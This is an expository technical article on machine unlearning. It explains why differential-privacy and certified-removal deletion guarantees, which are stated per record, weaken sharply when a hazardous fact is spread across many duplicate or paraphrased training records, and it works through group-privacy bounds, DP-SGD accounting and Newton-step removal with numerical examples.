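# How repeated hazardous content weakens data-deletion guarantees

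## What a deletion guarantee promises

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. It arose from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people demand the erasure of their data. A model can carry traces of that data long after a company has deleted the file. Developers have since found uses outside privacy. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) gives copyright violations by a deployed model as an example. Developers may also try to remove hazardous knowledge, for example by deleting the text that taught a language model how to make a weapon.

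Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the deletion worked. The guarantee covers individual pieces of data, but a dangerous fact can appear in many pieces, which is the main reason the guarantee is weaker for hazardous content.

### Corpus, record, request

A training corpus is all the data from which a model learns. For a language model, it is mostly text from the web. Developers divide the corpus into records and state guarantees per record, which can be a table row, a document, or a text sequence of fixed length. The choice of unit matters because a long web page can fill several sequences.

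Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit the records. The process is partly random, for instance in the order of the records, so the same corpus yields a somewhat different model on each run. A deletion guarantee therefore concerns the probability of getting each kind of model. It is a property of the procedure, so nobody can check it by inspecting a single finished model.

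A deletion request names records to remove from the training corpus. The obvious response is to delete them and retrain from scratch on the remaining records, called the retained data. This produces the reference model, against which the field judges removal. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces this standard to Cao and Yang in 2015, who considered a removal successful if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the data.

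Retraining a large model for every request costs too much to be practical. Huang and Canonne (2023) also point out, in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, that to be able to retrain, a company must keep the original data indefinitely, and a breach could then expose it. So researchers look for cheaper procedures that produce a model close to the reference model. In the terms of *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), *exact* unlearning must match the reference model, while *approximate* unlearning must come statistically close to it. The measure of closeness comes from differential privacy.

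### Differential privacy in numbers

Differential privacy is a limit on how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper, gave the original definition, and later work added a small allowance to it. With that allowance, the condition is:

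Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here A is the training procedure, D is a corpus, and D′ is the same corpus with one record added or removed. S is any set of possible models, for example all the models that answer a particular question correctly. The inequality must hold for every such pair of corpora, in both directions, and for every S. Epsilon (ε) sets the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) is an extra amount added to that bound.

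The factor grows exponentially with epsilon. The table omits delta and starts from an outcome that would occur in 1 of 1,000 training runs without the record.

| Epsilon | Largest factor (e^ε) | Largest frequency with the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 runs |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 1,000 runs |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 1,000 runs |
| 20 | about 485 million | no limit |

At epsilon 20, an outcome that would occur once in a billion runs without the record could occur in almost half of all runs with it. The inequality still holds, but it excludes very little that anyone would care about. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in its December 2023 draft guidance that an epsilon of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases. It found the protection less clear for values between 1 and 20, which many deployed systems use, because experiments show that values near 20 do not always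 protect people meaningfully, though much depends on the situation.

A small delta offers little protection unless it is far smaller than one over the number of records. The same draft describes a procedure that picks one person from a dataset of n people and publishes that person's data with no noise. This procedure meets the definition as long as delta is larger than 1/n. For a corpus of a billion records, then, a delta of one in 100,000 does not rule out publishing someone's entire record.

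Papers also differ on whether a one-record difference means removing a record or swapping it for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so, as Dwork and colleagues note, a guarantee of epsilon under removal can become one of twice epsilon under swapping. Two published epsilons are comparable only if the unit and the kind of change are the same.

### Certified removal

Certified removal applies the same inequality to a different pair of models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, start from a training procedure A, a corpus D and a record x. A removal mechanism M takes the trained model, the corpus and the record, and puts out a new model. M performs certified removal if, for every set S of models,

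e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S) / Pr(A(D without x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε

The numerator comes from the model after deletion and the denominator from the reference model. A relaxed version adds delta, which Guo and colleagues describe as an upper limit on the probability that the bound fails. Retraining from scratch satisfies the condition with epsilon equal to zero, because both models then come from the same procedure on the same data.

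The guarantee uses probabilities because requiring the new model's parameters to lie close to the reference model's is not enough. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each weight depends on exactly one training record and is zero if that record was never there. A removal method that shrinks a deleted record's weight to nearly zero produces a model very close to the reference model, but anyone who sees the tiny leftover weight can still tell that the record was in the data.

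Differential privacy already implies certified removal. The corpus D and the corpus D without x differ in one record, so if the training procedure is differentially private, the model trained on D is already within the factor e^ε of the reference model. The removal mechanism can then return the model unchanged, because no single record had much influence on it. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, note the slightly absurd consequence that a data holder could publish one differentially private result and then ignore every deletion request it receives.

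A model can allow exact deletion without being differentially private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and labels a new case by the closest stored one, is not differentially private, but removing a record from the store deletes it exactly. Differential privacy is the more demanding condition, and Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a significant amount of accuracy even at large epsilon. They place certified removal between the two extremes of full retraining and differentially private training.

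As stated, both definitions cover a single record. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, likewise notes that the certified-forgetting definitions it collects concern individual data points. A formulation by Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh, which Huang and Canonne adopt, covers a set of records. The requester submits up to m records together, and the result must be nearly indistinguishable from training without any of them. Huang and Canonne then consider the *deletion capacity*, the largest set a procedure can unlearn before the model's expected error exceeds a chosen tolerance. This is closer to what removing hazardous content requires, but someone still has to list the records to delete.

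### One fact on 40 pages

Suppose a hazardous fact, F, appears on 40 web pages in a training corpus, and each page is one record. Some of the pages are near-copies of one another, and others explain F in different words. A developer has a deletion guarantee for single records and wants a model that cannot state F.

If the developer deletes all 40 pages, the resulting model has to be compared with a reference model trained without them. The two training corpora differ by 40 records, so the guarantee for a single record is not enough. A bound for the group exists, but it loosens with every record in the group, so an epsilon that gives a strong guarantee for one page can be close to useless for 40.

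A different problem arises if the developer deletes only some of the pages. For example, a keyword search might find only 15 of them. The reference model is by definition retrained on the retained data, which include the other 25 pages, so it learns F. A better removal method therefore produces a model closer to one that can output F. Even complete retraining does not remove F, although its epsilon is zero, the best any certified method can achieve.

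Differentially private training has the same limitation, because a small epsilon bounds the effect of each page, and the model can still learn F from the others. Suppose that in 90 per cent of runs, training on 39 of the pages produces a model that states F correctly when asked. With epsilon at 0.1 and delta at zero, a strong guarantee by the usual standards, adding the fortieth page can move that figure only to somewhere between about 89 and 91 per cent. The range is this narrow because the inequality also applies to the 10 per cent of runs in which the model fails.

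Dwork and colleagues deliberately defined differential privacy so that a study could still reveal general facts. In their example, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. A differentially private study can show a strong link between smoking and lung disease, and the attacker then concludes that Alice is at high risk. He would have drawn the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study, so it isn't a privacy loss to her under the definition. A fact that 40 pages state looks much more like the link between smoking and disease than like Alice's entry in the dataset, because no single page is needed to learn it.

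NIST's *event-level privacy* protects single rows, since its neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction. NIST's draft guidance shows how this falls short with the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. A guarantee per transaction hides whether that customer bought one latte more or fewer, but it may not stop an attacker who knows everyone else's purchases from telling whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. The standard remedy in privacy work is to protect all of a customer's transactions together, for example by keeping at most k transactions from each person and adding proportionally more noise.

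That works because each transaction is linked to a customer. Web pages aren't labeled with the facts they state. To treat F as the unit, someone would have to find every page that conveys it, including pages that don't use the expected words. The developer wanted a guarantee largely because those pages are hard to find.

### What a regulator would be asking

A regulator worried about hazardous capability wants to know whether the model can state F, but the guarantee covers only whether the model could plausibly have come from a corpus without the deleted records. Privacy researchers make a similar complaint about the retraining standard. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* distinguishes what outputs are from what they reveal, and perfect retraining constrains only what they are.

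Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a median. Five people have the values 2, 4, 7, 9 and 12, and the published median is 7. The person with 9 asks for deletion, and the data holder recomputes the median faithfully, exactly as the reference requires. Taking the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 4, which exposes the value of someone who did not request deletion. They also prove a much stronger result, in which an attacker with a small number of deletable records reconstructs nearly the whole dataset. Their concern is privacy, so it does not carry over to F directly, but their example also shows that a model that matches the reference model is only as good as the reference model.

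A deletion guarantee can address the regulator's concern if two conditions hold. First, a model must not be able to learn F from the retained data, so that the reference model almost never outputs it. Second, the bound must cover all the records the model learned F from, taken together. Cohen and colleagues mention a definition of this kind as folklore in the field: differential privacy with parameters small enough to protect the whole group of deleted users at once. They find it too restrictive for ordinary privacy purposes because it forbids even publishing an exact sum. That objection has less force for hazardous content, since nobody needs the model to output F exactly.

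Suppose both conditions hold and the reference model states F in 1 of 1,000 runs, by a lucky inference from other material. If the bound for the whole group has an epsilon of 2, the model after deletion states F in at most 7.4 of 1,000 runs, plus delta. If epsilon is 20, the calculated limit is above 100% of runs, so the regulator learns nothing from it. The bound applies to the model's answers as well as its parameters, because no later computation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee.

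Whether the guarantee is useful therefore depends on the size of the group, which deduplication can shrink by removing repeated text from a corpus before training. Suppose 12 of the 40 pages are near-duplicates, texts that match except for small edits, and the developer keeps one of them, leaving 29 records. The other 28 pages are paraphrases, which state F in different words, so a program that looks for matching text would not remove them. The effective group is the set of records that still teach a model the same fact after deduplication, whatever their wording. Here it has 29 members, and a bound has to hold for all 29 at once to apply to F.

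## The group bound in a differentially private training run

Training with differential privacy bounds the effect of each page that states F. To bound the effect of all 40 pages together, a developer can imagine removing them from the corpus one at a time and apply the single-record inequality at each step.

### Removing one record at a time

Call the full corpus D0. Taking out one of the pages gives D1, taking out another gives D2, and so on down to D40, which contains none of them. D0 and D40 differ by 40 records, but each corpus in the sequence differs from the next by only one. With delta at zero, for any set S of models,

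Pr(A(D0) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D1) ∈ S) ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr(A(D2) ∈ S) ≤ … ≤ e^(40ε) · Pr(A(D40) ∈ S)

Changing k records one at a time takes k steps, and each step contributes one factor of e^ε to the bound. A guarantee of ε for one record therefore implies a guarantee of kε for any group of k records. The same steps in reverse give the bound in the other direction.

With a single-record epsilon of 0.1, the group epsilon for 40 pages is 4, so training on all of them can multiply the probability of any output by at most about 55. If the reference model states F in 1 of 1,000 runs, a model trained on the pages can state it in up to 55 of 1,000. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, express the same limit as guessing accuracy. Someone who guesses from the finished model whether k particular records were in the data can be right at most e^(kε)/(1 +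 e^(kε)) of the time. At epsilon 0.1, that is 52.5 per cent for one page and 98 per cent for 40.

Delta complicates the argument, because each step adds an allowance and every earlier factor multiplies it. Write p0 for the probability of S under D0, p1 for its probability under D1, and so on. Two steps give

p0 ≤ e^ε · p1 + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p2 + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · p2 + (1 + e^ε) · δ

After k steps the allowance is δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which equals δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Jagielski and colleagues state the group lemma in this form. A more common version replaces each of the k terms with e^(kε), which is larger than any of them, giving the pair (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ).

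Only epsilon grows roughly linearly with the size of the group, while the factor e^(kε) and the allowance both grow exponentially. The table starts from a single-record epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, and uses the sharper form of the allowance.

| Records in the group | Group epsilon | Largest factor | Group delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.000017 |
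| 10 | 5 | 148 | 0.00023 |
| 20 | 10 | about 22,000 | 0.034 |
| 29 | 14.5 | about 2 million | above 1 |
| 40 | 20 | about 485 million | above 1 |

Once delta reaches 1, the inequality holds for any two procedures, so it guarantees nothing. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, put this point at a group size on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε. That is about 28 records here, and the exact sum passes 1 at 27. Shrinking the group from 40 pages to 29 by deduplication would therefore not restore this guarantee. For a group epsilon of 2, the developer would need a single-record epsilon of 0.05 with 40 pages and about 0.07 with 29.

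### Measures suited to Gaussian noise

A training run satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, which form a curve where a smaller δ comes with a larger ε. The step-by-step argument uses only one point on that curve, so its bound is much looser than necessary when the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped).

Bun and Steinke's alternative, zero-concentrated differential privacy, describes the curve with one number, rho (ρ). The *privacy loss* is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under one corpus and its probability under the other. Pure epsilon caps this loss. With rho, the loss can occasionally be large, provided that large values are about as rare as under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how far apart the two output distributions are, must be at most ρα for every α above 1.

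Bun and Steinke prove that ρ for one record becomes k²ρ for a group of k. For example, suppose a procedure computes a number that one record can change by at most Δ, and publishes it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then ρ is Δ²/(2σ²). A group of k records can change the number by as much as kΔ, and replacing Δ with kΔ gives exactly k²ρ, so no smaller bound holds in general.

Another measure is the Gaussian parameter, μ, which in this example is Δ/σ. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two bell curves that an observer has to tell apart. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) cites the standard rule, due to Dong, Roth and Su, that μ becomes kμ for a group of k. Since ρ equals μ²/2 for Gaussian noise, this matches the rule for ρ.

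For any delta, a procedure with a given ρ has an epsilon of at most ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)), and for a group of k records, k²ρ replaces ρ. If the noise is ten times as large as the effect of one record, ρ is 0.005. With delta fixed at one in a million, epsilon is then about 0.53 for one record, 5.8 for ten and 29 for forty. A developer who instead started from the pair (0.53, one in a million) and removed records one at a time would have a meaningless guarantee well before 40 records, because delta would grow at each step. Epsilon at 40 records is about 55 times its single-record value, because the k²ρ term, negligible for one record, contributes 8 of the 29. Even epsilon, then, grows approximately linearly only for small groups.

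### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. In each round they take a batch of records and compute a gradient, a vector that shows how small changes to the parameters would change the model's error on those records. They then move the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD, the differentially private version, limits each record's contribution and adds random noise to obscure it. Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with an epsilon of 2 per text sequence.

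1. Draw a random batch. Under Poisson sampling, each record enters the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a limit L to length L, and leave the others alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σL to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Move the parameters against the noisy sum, scaled by a step size.

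σ is the noise multiplier. When σ is 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation equal to the maximum length of one record's clipped gradient. Clipping gives no formal privacy on its own, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, but it limits how much the noise has to hide. Sampling also helps, because when q is 1/100, a given record is left out of about 99 rounds in 100, and an observer does not know which ones.

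Every round leaks a little information, so researchers add up the privacy loss over the whole run, which they call accounting. Most of the progress on DP-SGD's guarantees has come from better accounting of the same algorithm. Jagielski and colleagues estimate that successive analyses have lowered the proven epsilon by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with the naive calculation.

### 2,000 rounds, nine records

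Ganesh (2024) did this accounting for groups in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*. His test case is a common benchmark, 20 passes over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which comes to 2,000 rounds with a sampling rate of 1/100. He set the group's target delta at one in a million.

The usual method at the time was to compute a single-record guarantee and convert it with the lemma above. TensorFlow Privacy, an open-source library that does this, returned an epsilon of infinity for every group of nine or more records at a noise multiplier of 1. This infinity comes from numerical error and doesn't measure how much the training run leaks. To end with a delta of one in a million for a group of k records, the software has to start from a single-record delta smaller by a factor of k·e^(kε). If the single-record epsilon were 3, nine records would require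 a starting delta of about 2 × 10^(−19), and the software's arithmetic becomes unreliable at such values.

Ganesh avoided the conversion by analysing the group directly. In one round, after subtracting everything that the two corpora have in common, the noisy sum follows a bell curve centred on zero if the group is absent. If the group is present, j of its k records are in the batch, where j follows a binomial distribution, and together they shift the centre by at most j, in units of L. For nine records at a sampling rate of 1/100, the batch contains none of them in about 91.4 per cent of rounds, one in 8.3 per cent and two or more in 0.3 per cent. An observer therefore has to distinguish one bell curve from a mixture of ten, centred on 0 to 9 and weighted by the binomial probabilities. Ganesh computed the distribution of the privacy loss for that comparison, combined it with itself 2,000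 times, and found the smallest epsilon that meets the target delta.

He compared the result with k times the single-record epsilon, which is a straight line in k. The tight epsilon stayed close to this line even at values of about 50, while the generic conversion grew exponentially over the same range. For nine records at a noise multiplier of 1, his method gave a finite value near the line. Fixed-size batches gave almost the same curves when he doubled the noise multiplier.

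This helps with small and medium-sized groups, where the generic method can return infinity even though the run has a usable bound, but it does little for large ones. An epsilon of 50 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 5 × 10^21, which is no more informative to a regulator than infinity. Better accounting removes the exponential excess, but linear growth remains, and refining the same analysis further cannot remove it for this kind of training.

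### Why duplicates are the worst case

Ganesh constructs a case that reaches the bound, which shows that it cannot be lowered in general. The model has one parameter, θ. Every ordinary record has a loss of zero and so a gradient of zero, while each of the k sensitive records has a loss of −θ and so a gradient of −1, whatever the value of θ. When j of the sensitive records are in the batch, the sum of the gradients shifts by exactly j, the most the proof allows. The resulting distributions are exactly those in the calculation, so the calculated epsilon is the true one.

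The k records reach the bound because their gradients are identical. The length of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their lengths, and the two are equal only when all the gradients point the same way. If nine records had gradients in unrelated directions, an observer would have to watch nine directions, each with a 1 per cent chance of a push in any round, and evidence would build up slowly. With nine copies, the observer watches one direction, which has a nearly 9 per cent chance of a push in any round. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also uses identical records for its worst case, which compares a dataset of zeros with the same dataset plus m ones.

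Under a related condition from Van Dijk and colleagues, the step-by-step bound is tight only if the same test best separates the two corpora at every step. Copies of a page come close to meeting this condition because each one makes the model more likely to give the same answer to the same question. Exact copies always have the same gradient at the same point in training, and near-duplicates should have very similar ones. The gradients of paraphrases of F point at least partly in the same direction, though how closely they align has to be measured.

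Ganesh's example is harsher than a real training run in two ways. First, the observer sees the parameters after every round, whereas a regulator or a user sees only the finished model. Known proofs that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy require extra assumptions, such as a convex loss, which neural networks do not satisfy. Ganesh conjectures that the improvement for general losses is marginal, possibly zero. Second, the sensitive records contribute as much as clipping allows in every round. Once a real model has learned F, the gradients from pages about F probably shrink below the clipping limit, and later copies then contribute less than the bound assumes.

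Jagielski and colleagues used duplicates to measure how much DP-SGD leaks in practice. They replaced k random rows of an image dataset with k copies of one specially chosen record, because a single record usually changes the model too little to detect. They trained many models with and without the copies and counted how often a test on the finished model gave a positive result in each case. The logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, divided by k, is a lower bound on the single-record epsilon. For some natural training settings, these lower bounds came within about a factor of ten of the proven upper bounds. That is still a wide gap, but the experiment shows that copies can detectably change a finished model despite the clipping and noise.

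### The square-root result

Van Dijk and colleagues derive a slower rate, in which the Gaussian parameter grows with the square root of k, so ρ grows linearly in k instead of quadratically. They analyse training with shuffling, in which the developer randomly reorders the records before each pass and uses each record exactly once per pass.

If k records land in k different rounds, each of those rounds uses only one of them and has a Gaussian parameter of 1/σ. Parameters from separate rounds combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √k/σ for one pass and √(kE)/σ for E such passes. If all k records landed in the same round, the parameter for that pass would be k/σ.

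The result therefore depends on keeping the records in separate batches. With ordinary clipping of each record, the result holds approximately when k² times the batch size is small compared with the number of records in the corpus. In the CIFAR-10 example, with batches of 500 and a group of 40, that ratio is about 16, which is far too large. For the same group in a corpus of a billion records with batches of 1,000, the ratio would be 0.0016, which is small enough. The developer can also use batch clipping, which clips the combined gradient of the whole batch. Several copies in one batch then can't change the update more than one copy could, so the square-root rate holds for any k.

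However, the proof assumes an observer who knows how the group's records are distributed across the rounds. In an ordinary analysis of DP-SGD, much of the protection comes from the observer not knowing this, so van Dijk and colleagues start from a much weaker guarantee for a single record. They say so in a disclaimer at the top of their paper, and add that their result does not improve on existing work.

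For the CIFAR-10 schedule at a noise multiplier of 1, an approximation that van Dijk and colleagues quote for the ordinary analysis gives a single-record parameter of roughly 0.8, while their own formula gives √20, or about 4.5. For a group of k records, the first parameter grows linearly with k and the second grows with √k, so the second is smaller only above about 34 records. By then both are near 26, which means an observer would be telling apart two bell curves whose centres are 26 standard deviations apart, and the guarantee offers no protection. The slower growth rate is therefore correct under its assumptions but does not give a useful bound for F.

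### Paying for the whole group

The developer can also choose the group epsilon first and add enough noise to reach it. Lower bounds from Jiang and colleagues imply that this noise has to grow in proportion to the size of the group. Sampling reduces the noise needed, but the noise still grows with the group. For a group of 100 records and a sampling rate of 1/100, a batch contains one of them on average, and at most five with a probability of at least 93 per cent. At a fixed sampling rate, though, doubling the group doubles the expected number in each batch.

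Poor accounting greatly overstates a group's privacy loss. The existing conversion for Rényi-based guarantees works only for groups whose size is a power of two, and it triples the bound on privacy loss with each doubling, so the bound grows roughly as the group size to the power 1.58. Jiang and colleagues analysed the sampled group directly, as Ganesh did, but derived closed formulas. Their method needed less than a tenth of the noise in several settings.

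Jiang and colleagues then trained image classifiers on three standard datasets with a group epsilon of 4 and groups of 8 to 64 records. For groups of up to 16 records, the old and new accounting gave models of similar accuracy. From 32 upwards, the models with the old accounting were clearly worse. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained that way fell to about 10 per cent accuracy, the same as random guessing among the dataset's ten classes. The new accounting kept accuracy much higher, but it still declined as the groups grew. Jiang and colleagues conclude that noise in proportion to group size can do significant damage, and they suggest looking for a weaker definition of group privacy. These were small models trained on tens of thousands of images, so the exact accuracies do not carry over to language models.

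Group privacy protects every possible set of m records, so a developer without a list of the pages that state F needs enough noise to cover any 40 pages in the corpus, including 40 unrelated recipes. This noise also makes the model less accurate on harmless subjects.

The developer must also choose the group size before training. Suppose the noise gives an epsilon of 4 and a delta of one in 100,000 for groups of 40, and F turns out to be on 400 pages. Removing the pages in ten blocks of 40 gives a group epsilon of 40. Under this generic conversion, the group delta passes 1 at the fourth block, so the conversion guarantees nothing for groups of 160 pages or more.

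## Removing many records from a linear classifier

Differentially private training has to protect every possible group of records before anyone asks for a deletion. With certified removal, a developer can do most of the work after a request names particular records, and only for those records. Guo and colleagues built a certified removal mechanism for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of a record by a learned weight, adds the results and chooses a label based on the total. It cannot output F, but its mathematics is simple enough to show exactly how a removal guarantee weakens as more records are deleted.

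### One Newton step

Training picks the weight vector w that minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is record i, yᵢ is its correct label and n is the number of records. The loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's answer is from the label. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the logistic loss, the standard choice for yes-or-no labels, L has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point, w*.

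Deleting a record changes the bowl slightly, and its lowest point moves. The mechanism estimates the move from the slope and the curvature of the new bowl at w*. The old slope there is zero, so the new slope is the deleted record's contribution with the sign reversed. Call that contribution Δ. It consists of the gradient of the record's loss plus the record's share of the penalty, λw*. The curvature is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records. One step of Newton's method then gives the new weights:

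w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

In least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step lands on the new minimum, and removal has an epsilon of zero without any noise. The curvature of the logistic loss varies with the weights, so the step misses the minimum slightly. The slope that remains at w⁻, called the *gradient residual*, measures this error.

Two constants limit its length. C is the longest gradient that any one record can have, and γ is the fastest rate at which the second derivative of the loss can change. If no record is longer than 1, the logistic loss has C = 1 and γ = 1/4. The penalty keeps the λw* part of Δ no longer than C, so Δ as a whole has length at most 2C. The penalty also gives the bowl a curvature of at least λ(n−1) in every direction, so the step H⁻¹Δ has length at most 2C/(λ(n−1)). Over a step of that length the curvature can change by at most γ(n−1) times the length.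 Multiplying this change by the length of the step once more gives the bound:

residual ≤ γ(n−1) · (2C/(λ(n−1)))² = 4γC²/(λ²(n−1))

### Hiding the residual

Even a small residual can reveal a deletion, because its direction depends on the deleted record. Guo and colleagues therefore draw a random vector b before training and add b·w to the loss, which tilts it in a direction that an observer does not know.

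For any final weights, exactly one value of the random vector b makes them minimize the training loss on the remaining records. Retraining produces those weights only if it draws that value, while the removal mechanism produces them if it draws a value that differs from it by the residual. Comparing the two models therefore means comparing the probabilities of drawing two vectors at most r apart, where r is the bound on the residual.

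Suppose the density of b is proportional to e^(−s·‖b‖), where a smaller s means more noise. Two vectors a distance r apart then have densities that differ by at most a factor e^(s·r), so the mechanism achieves certified removal with an epsilon of s·r and a delta of zero. Gaussian noise also works, but it requires a small nonzero delta. Either way, the developer fixes the noise at training time, and epsilon grows with the residual afterward.

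### One at a time or all at once

A developer who has to delete several records can repeat the Newton step for each one. After the first removal, w⁻ exactly minimizes a slightly different loss, which is the old loss plus a linear term determined by the residual. The second removal starts from w⁻ and adds a new residual whose length is within the same single-record bound. After T removals, the combined residual is therefore at most T times as long as that bound.

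The alternative is a single step for the whole batch. Δ is now a sum over m records, so it can be m times as long, and the bound contains its square:

residual ≤ 4γm²C²/(λ²(n−m))

For the logistic constants with λ = 0.01 and a million records, one removal leaves a residual of at most 0.01. If s is 10, that removal has an epsilon of 0.1. The two formulas then give the values in the table.

| Records removed | Residual, one at a time | Epsilon | Residual, all at once | Epsilon |
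| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 29 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 84 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 4 | 16 | 160 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | about 100 | about 1,000 |

Removing 40 records one at a time gives an epsilon of 4, the same as the step-by-step bound for differentially private training with a single-record epsilon of 0.1. Removing them in one batch gives an epsilon of 160, because the mechanism computes the curvature only once, at the old weights, and then takes a long step away from them. Reducing the batch to 29 records lowers epsilon to 84, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee.

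The same inequalities show that the batch bound is of little use for large groups. If the developer leaves w* untouched, the residual on the remaining records is −Δ, whose length is at most 2mC. For 100 records that limit is 200, only twice the bound after a batch removal. From about 200 records, the batch bound is looser than the bound for doing nothing.

Guo and colleagues' algorithm adds up the residual bounds of all removals so far and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. With a target epsilon of 1, the example allows ten removals, made one at a time, before a full retraining. A developer can allow more removals by adding more noise or increasing λ, since doubling λ cuts the bound to a quarter, but both make the classifier less accurate.

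### Tighter bounds from the data

The formulas above assume the worst case for every record. After a removal, the developer can use the actual step and remaining data to compute the bound γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖, where X is the matrix of remaining records. In a test on separating handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case one, and the true residual was much smaller still.

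Guo and colleagues trained a linear classifier for scene recognition on a million images, using features from a network that others had trained on public data. By letting accuracy fall from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, they could expect to remove more than 10,000 images at an epsilon of 1 before having to retrain. Each removal took about half a second, while training took about two minutes.

That number depends on which records are removed. Removing oddly shaped digits took the largest steps and removing typical ones the smallest, because a model tends to memorise the details of outliers. Once a model has learned a fact, each record about it probably has a small gradient, which makes a group of such records easier to remove. But the gradients also point in similar directions, which is the worst case for removing a group. The experiments did not test related records separately, so they do not show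 which effect is stronger.

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove the first effect for convex losses. With an ordinary squared penalty, the old weights are at most (m/N) · π/μ from the retrained ones, where m/N is the share of the data to delete, μ is the strength of the penalty, and π measures how badly the retrained model predicts the deleted records. If the retrained model predicts those records well, the weights barely have to move. Records of a hazardous fact are therefore easiest to remove when the model can still learn the fact from the retained data.

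They also take as many Newton steps as they need to come within a chosen distance of the retrained weights, then add noise in proportion to that distance. Deleting a larger group therefore takes more steps, but epsilon stays where the developer set it. The main term in the number of steps grows with the square root of the share deleted. The quadratic growth in the batch bound comes from stopping after one step, so a developer can avoid it by running more steps. Their proof covers logistic regression and similar linear models, and it assumes that training reached the exact minimum.

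### Deletion capacity

Newton steps need the remaining training data, or at least detailed statistics about them. Huang and Canonne studied what is possible without any such side information, when the procedure sees only the trained model and the records to delete. They measure it by deletion capacity, with α as the tolerance for error above the best achievable. For convex losses whose slope has a fixed limit, the capacity is of the order

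n · ε · α / √(d · log(1/δ))

where d is the number of parameters. Differentially private training reaches this order without any further removal step. The proof takes the group rule in which ρ becomes k²ρ and adds enough noise to cover m records. Huang and Canonne also construct a linear loss for which no procedure without side information can do better, so the bound is tight up to a constant.

For a million records, 1,000 parameters, an epsilon of 1, an α of 0.01 and a delta of one in a million, the formula gives a deletion capacity of about 85 records, assuming the omitted constant is 1. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, √α replaces α and the capacity rises to about 850. Capacity grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, so 40 pages are easier to cover in a larger one. It shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters,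 which suggests it would be low for large models.

Capacity counts records without regard to their content, so 40 copies of a page use up as much of it as 40 unrelated pages.

The guarantee also weakens when deletion requests arrive separately. Huang and Canonne prove that k requests in a row, each with a guarantee of ε, have a joint guarantee of kε, provided that the procedure leaves the model unchanged when a request is empty. A developer who finds the pages about F in four separate searches, and makes a request after each, therefore has a joint guarantee of 4ε.

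Sekhari and his co-authors, who introduced deletion capacity, had already shown that procedures with side information can delete strictly more records. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) gives one reason this information matters. A forget-only procedure uses only the trained model and the records to delete. If two corpora produce the same model but have reference models that are far apart after the same records are deleted, the procedure cannot match both. No useful forget-only procedure can then keep one finite epsilon for all corpora and all requests.

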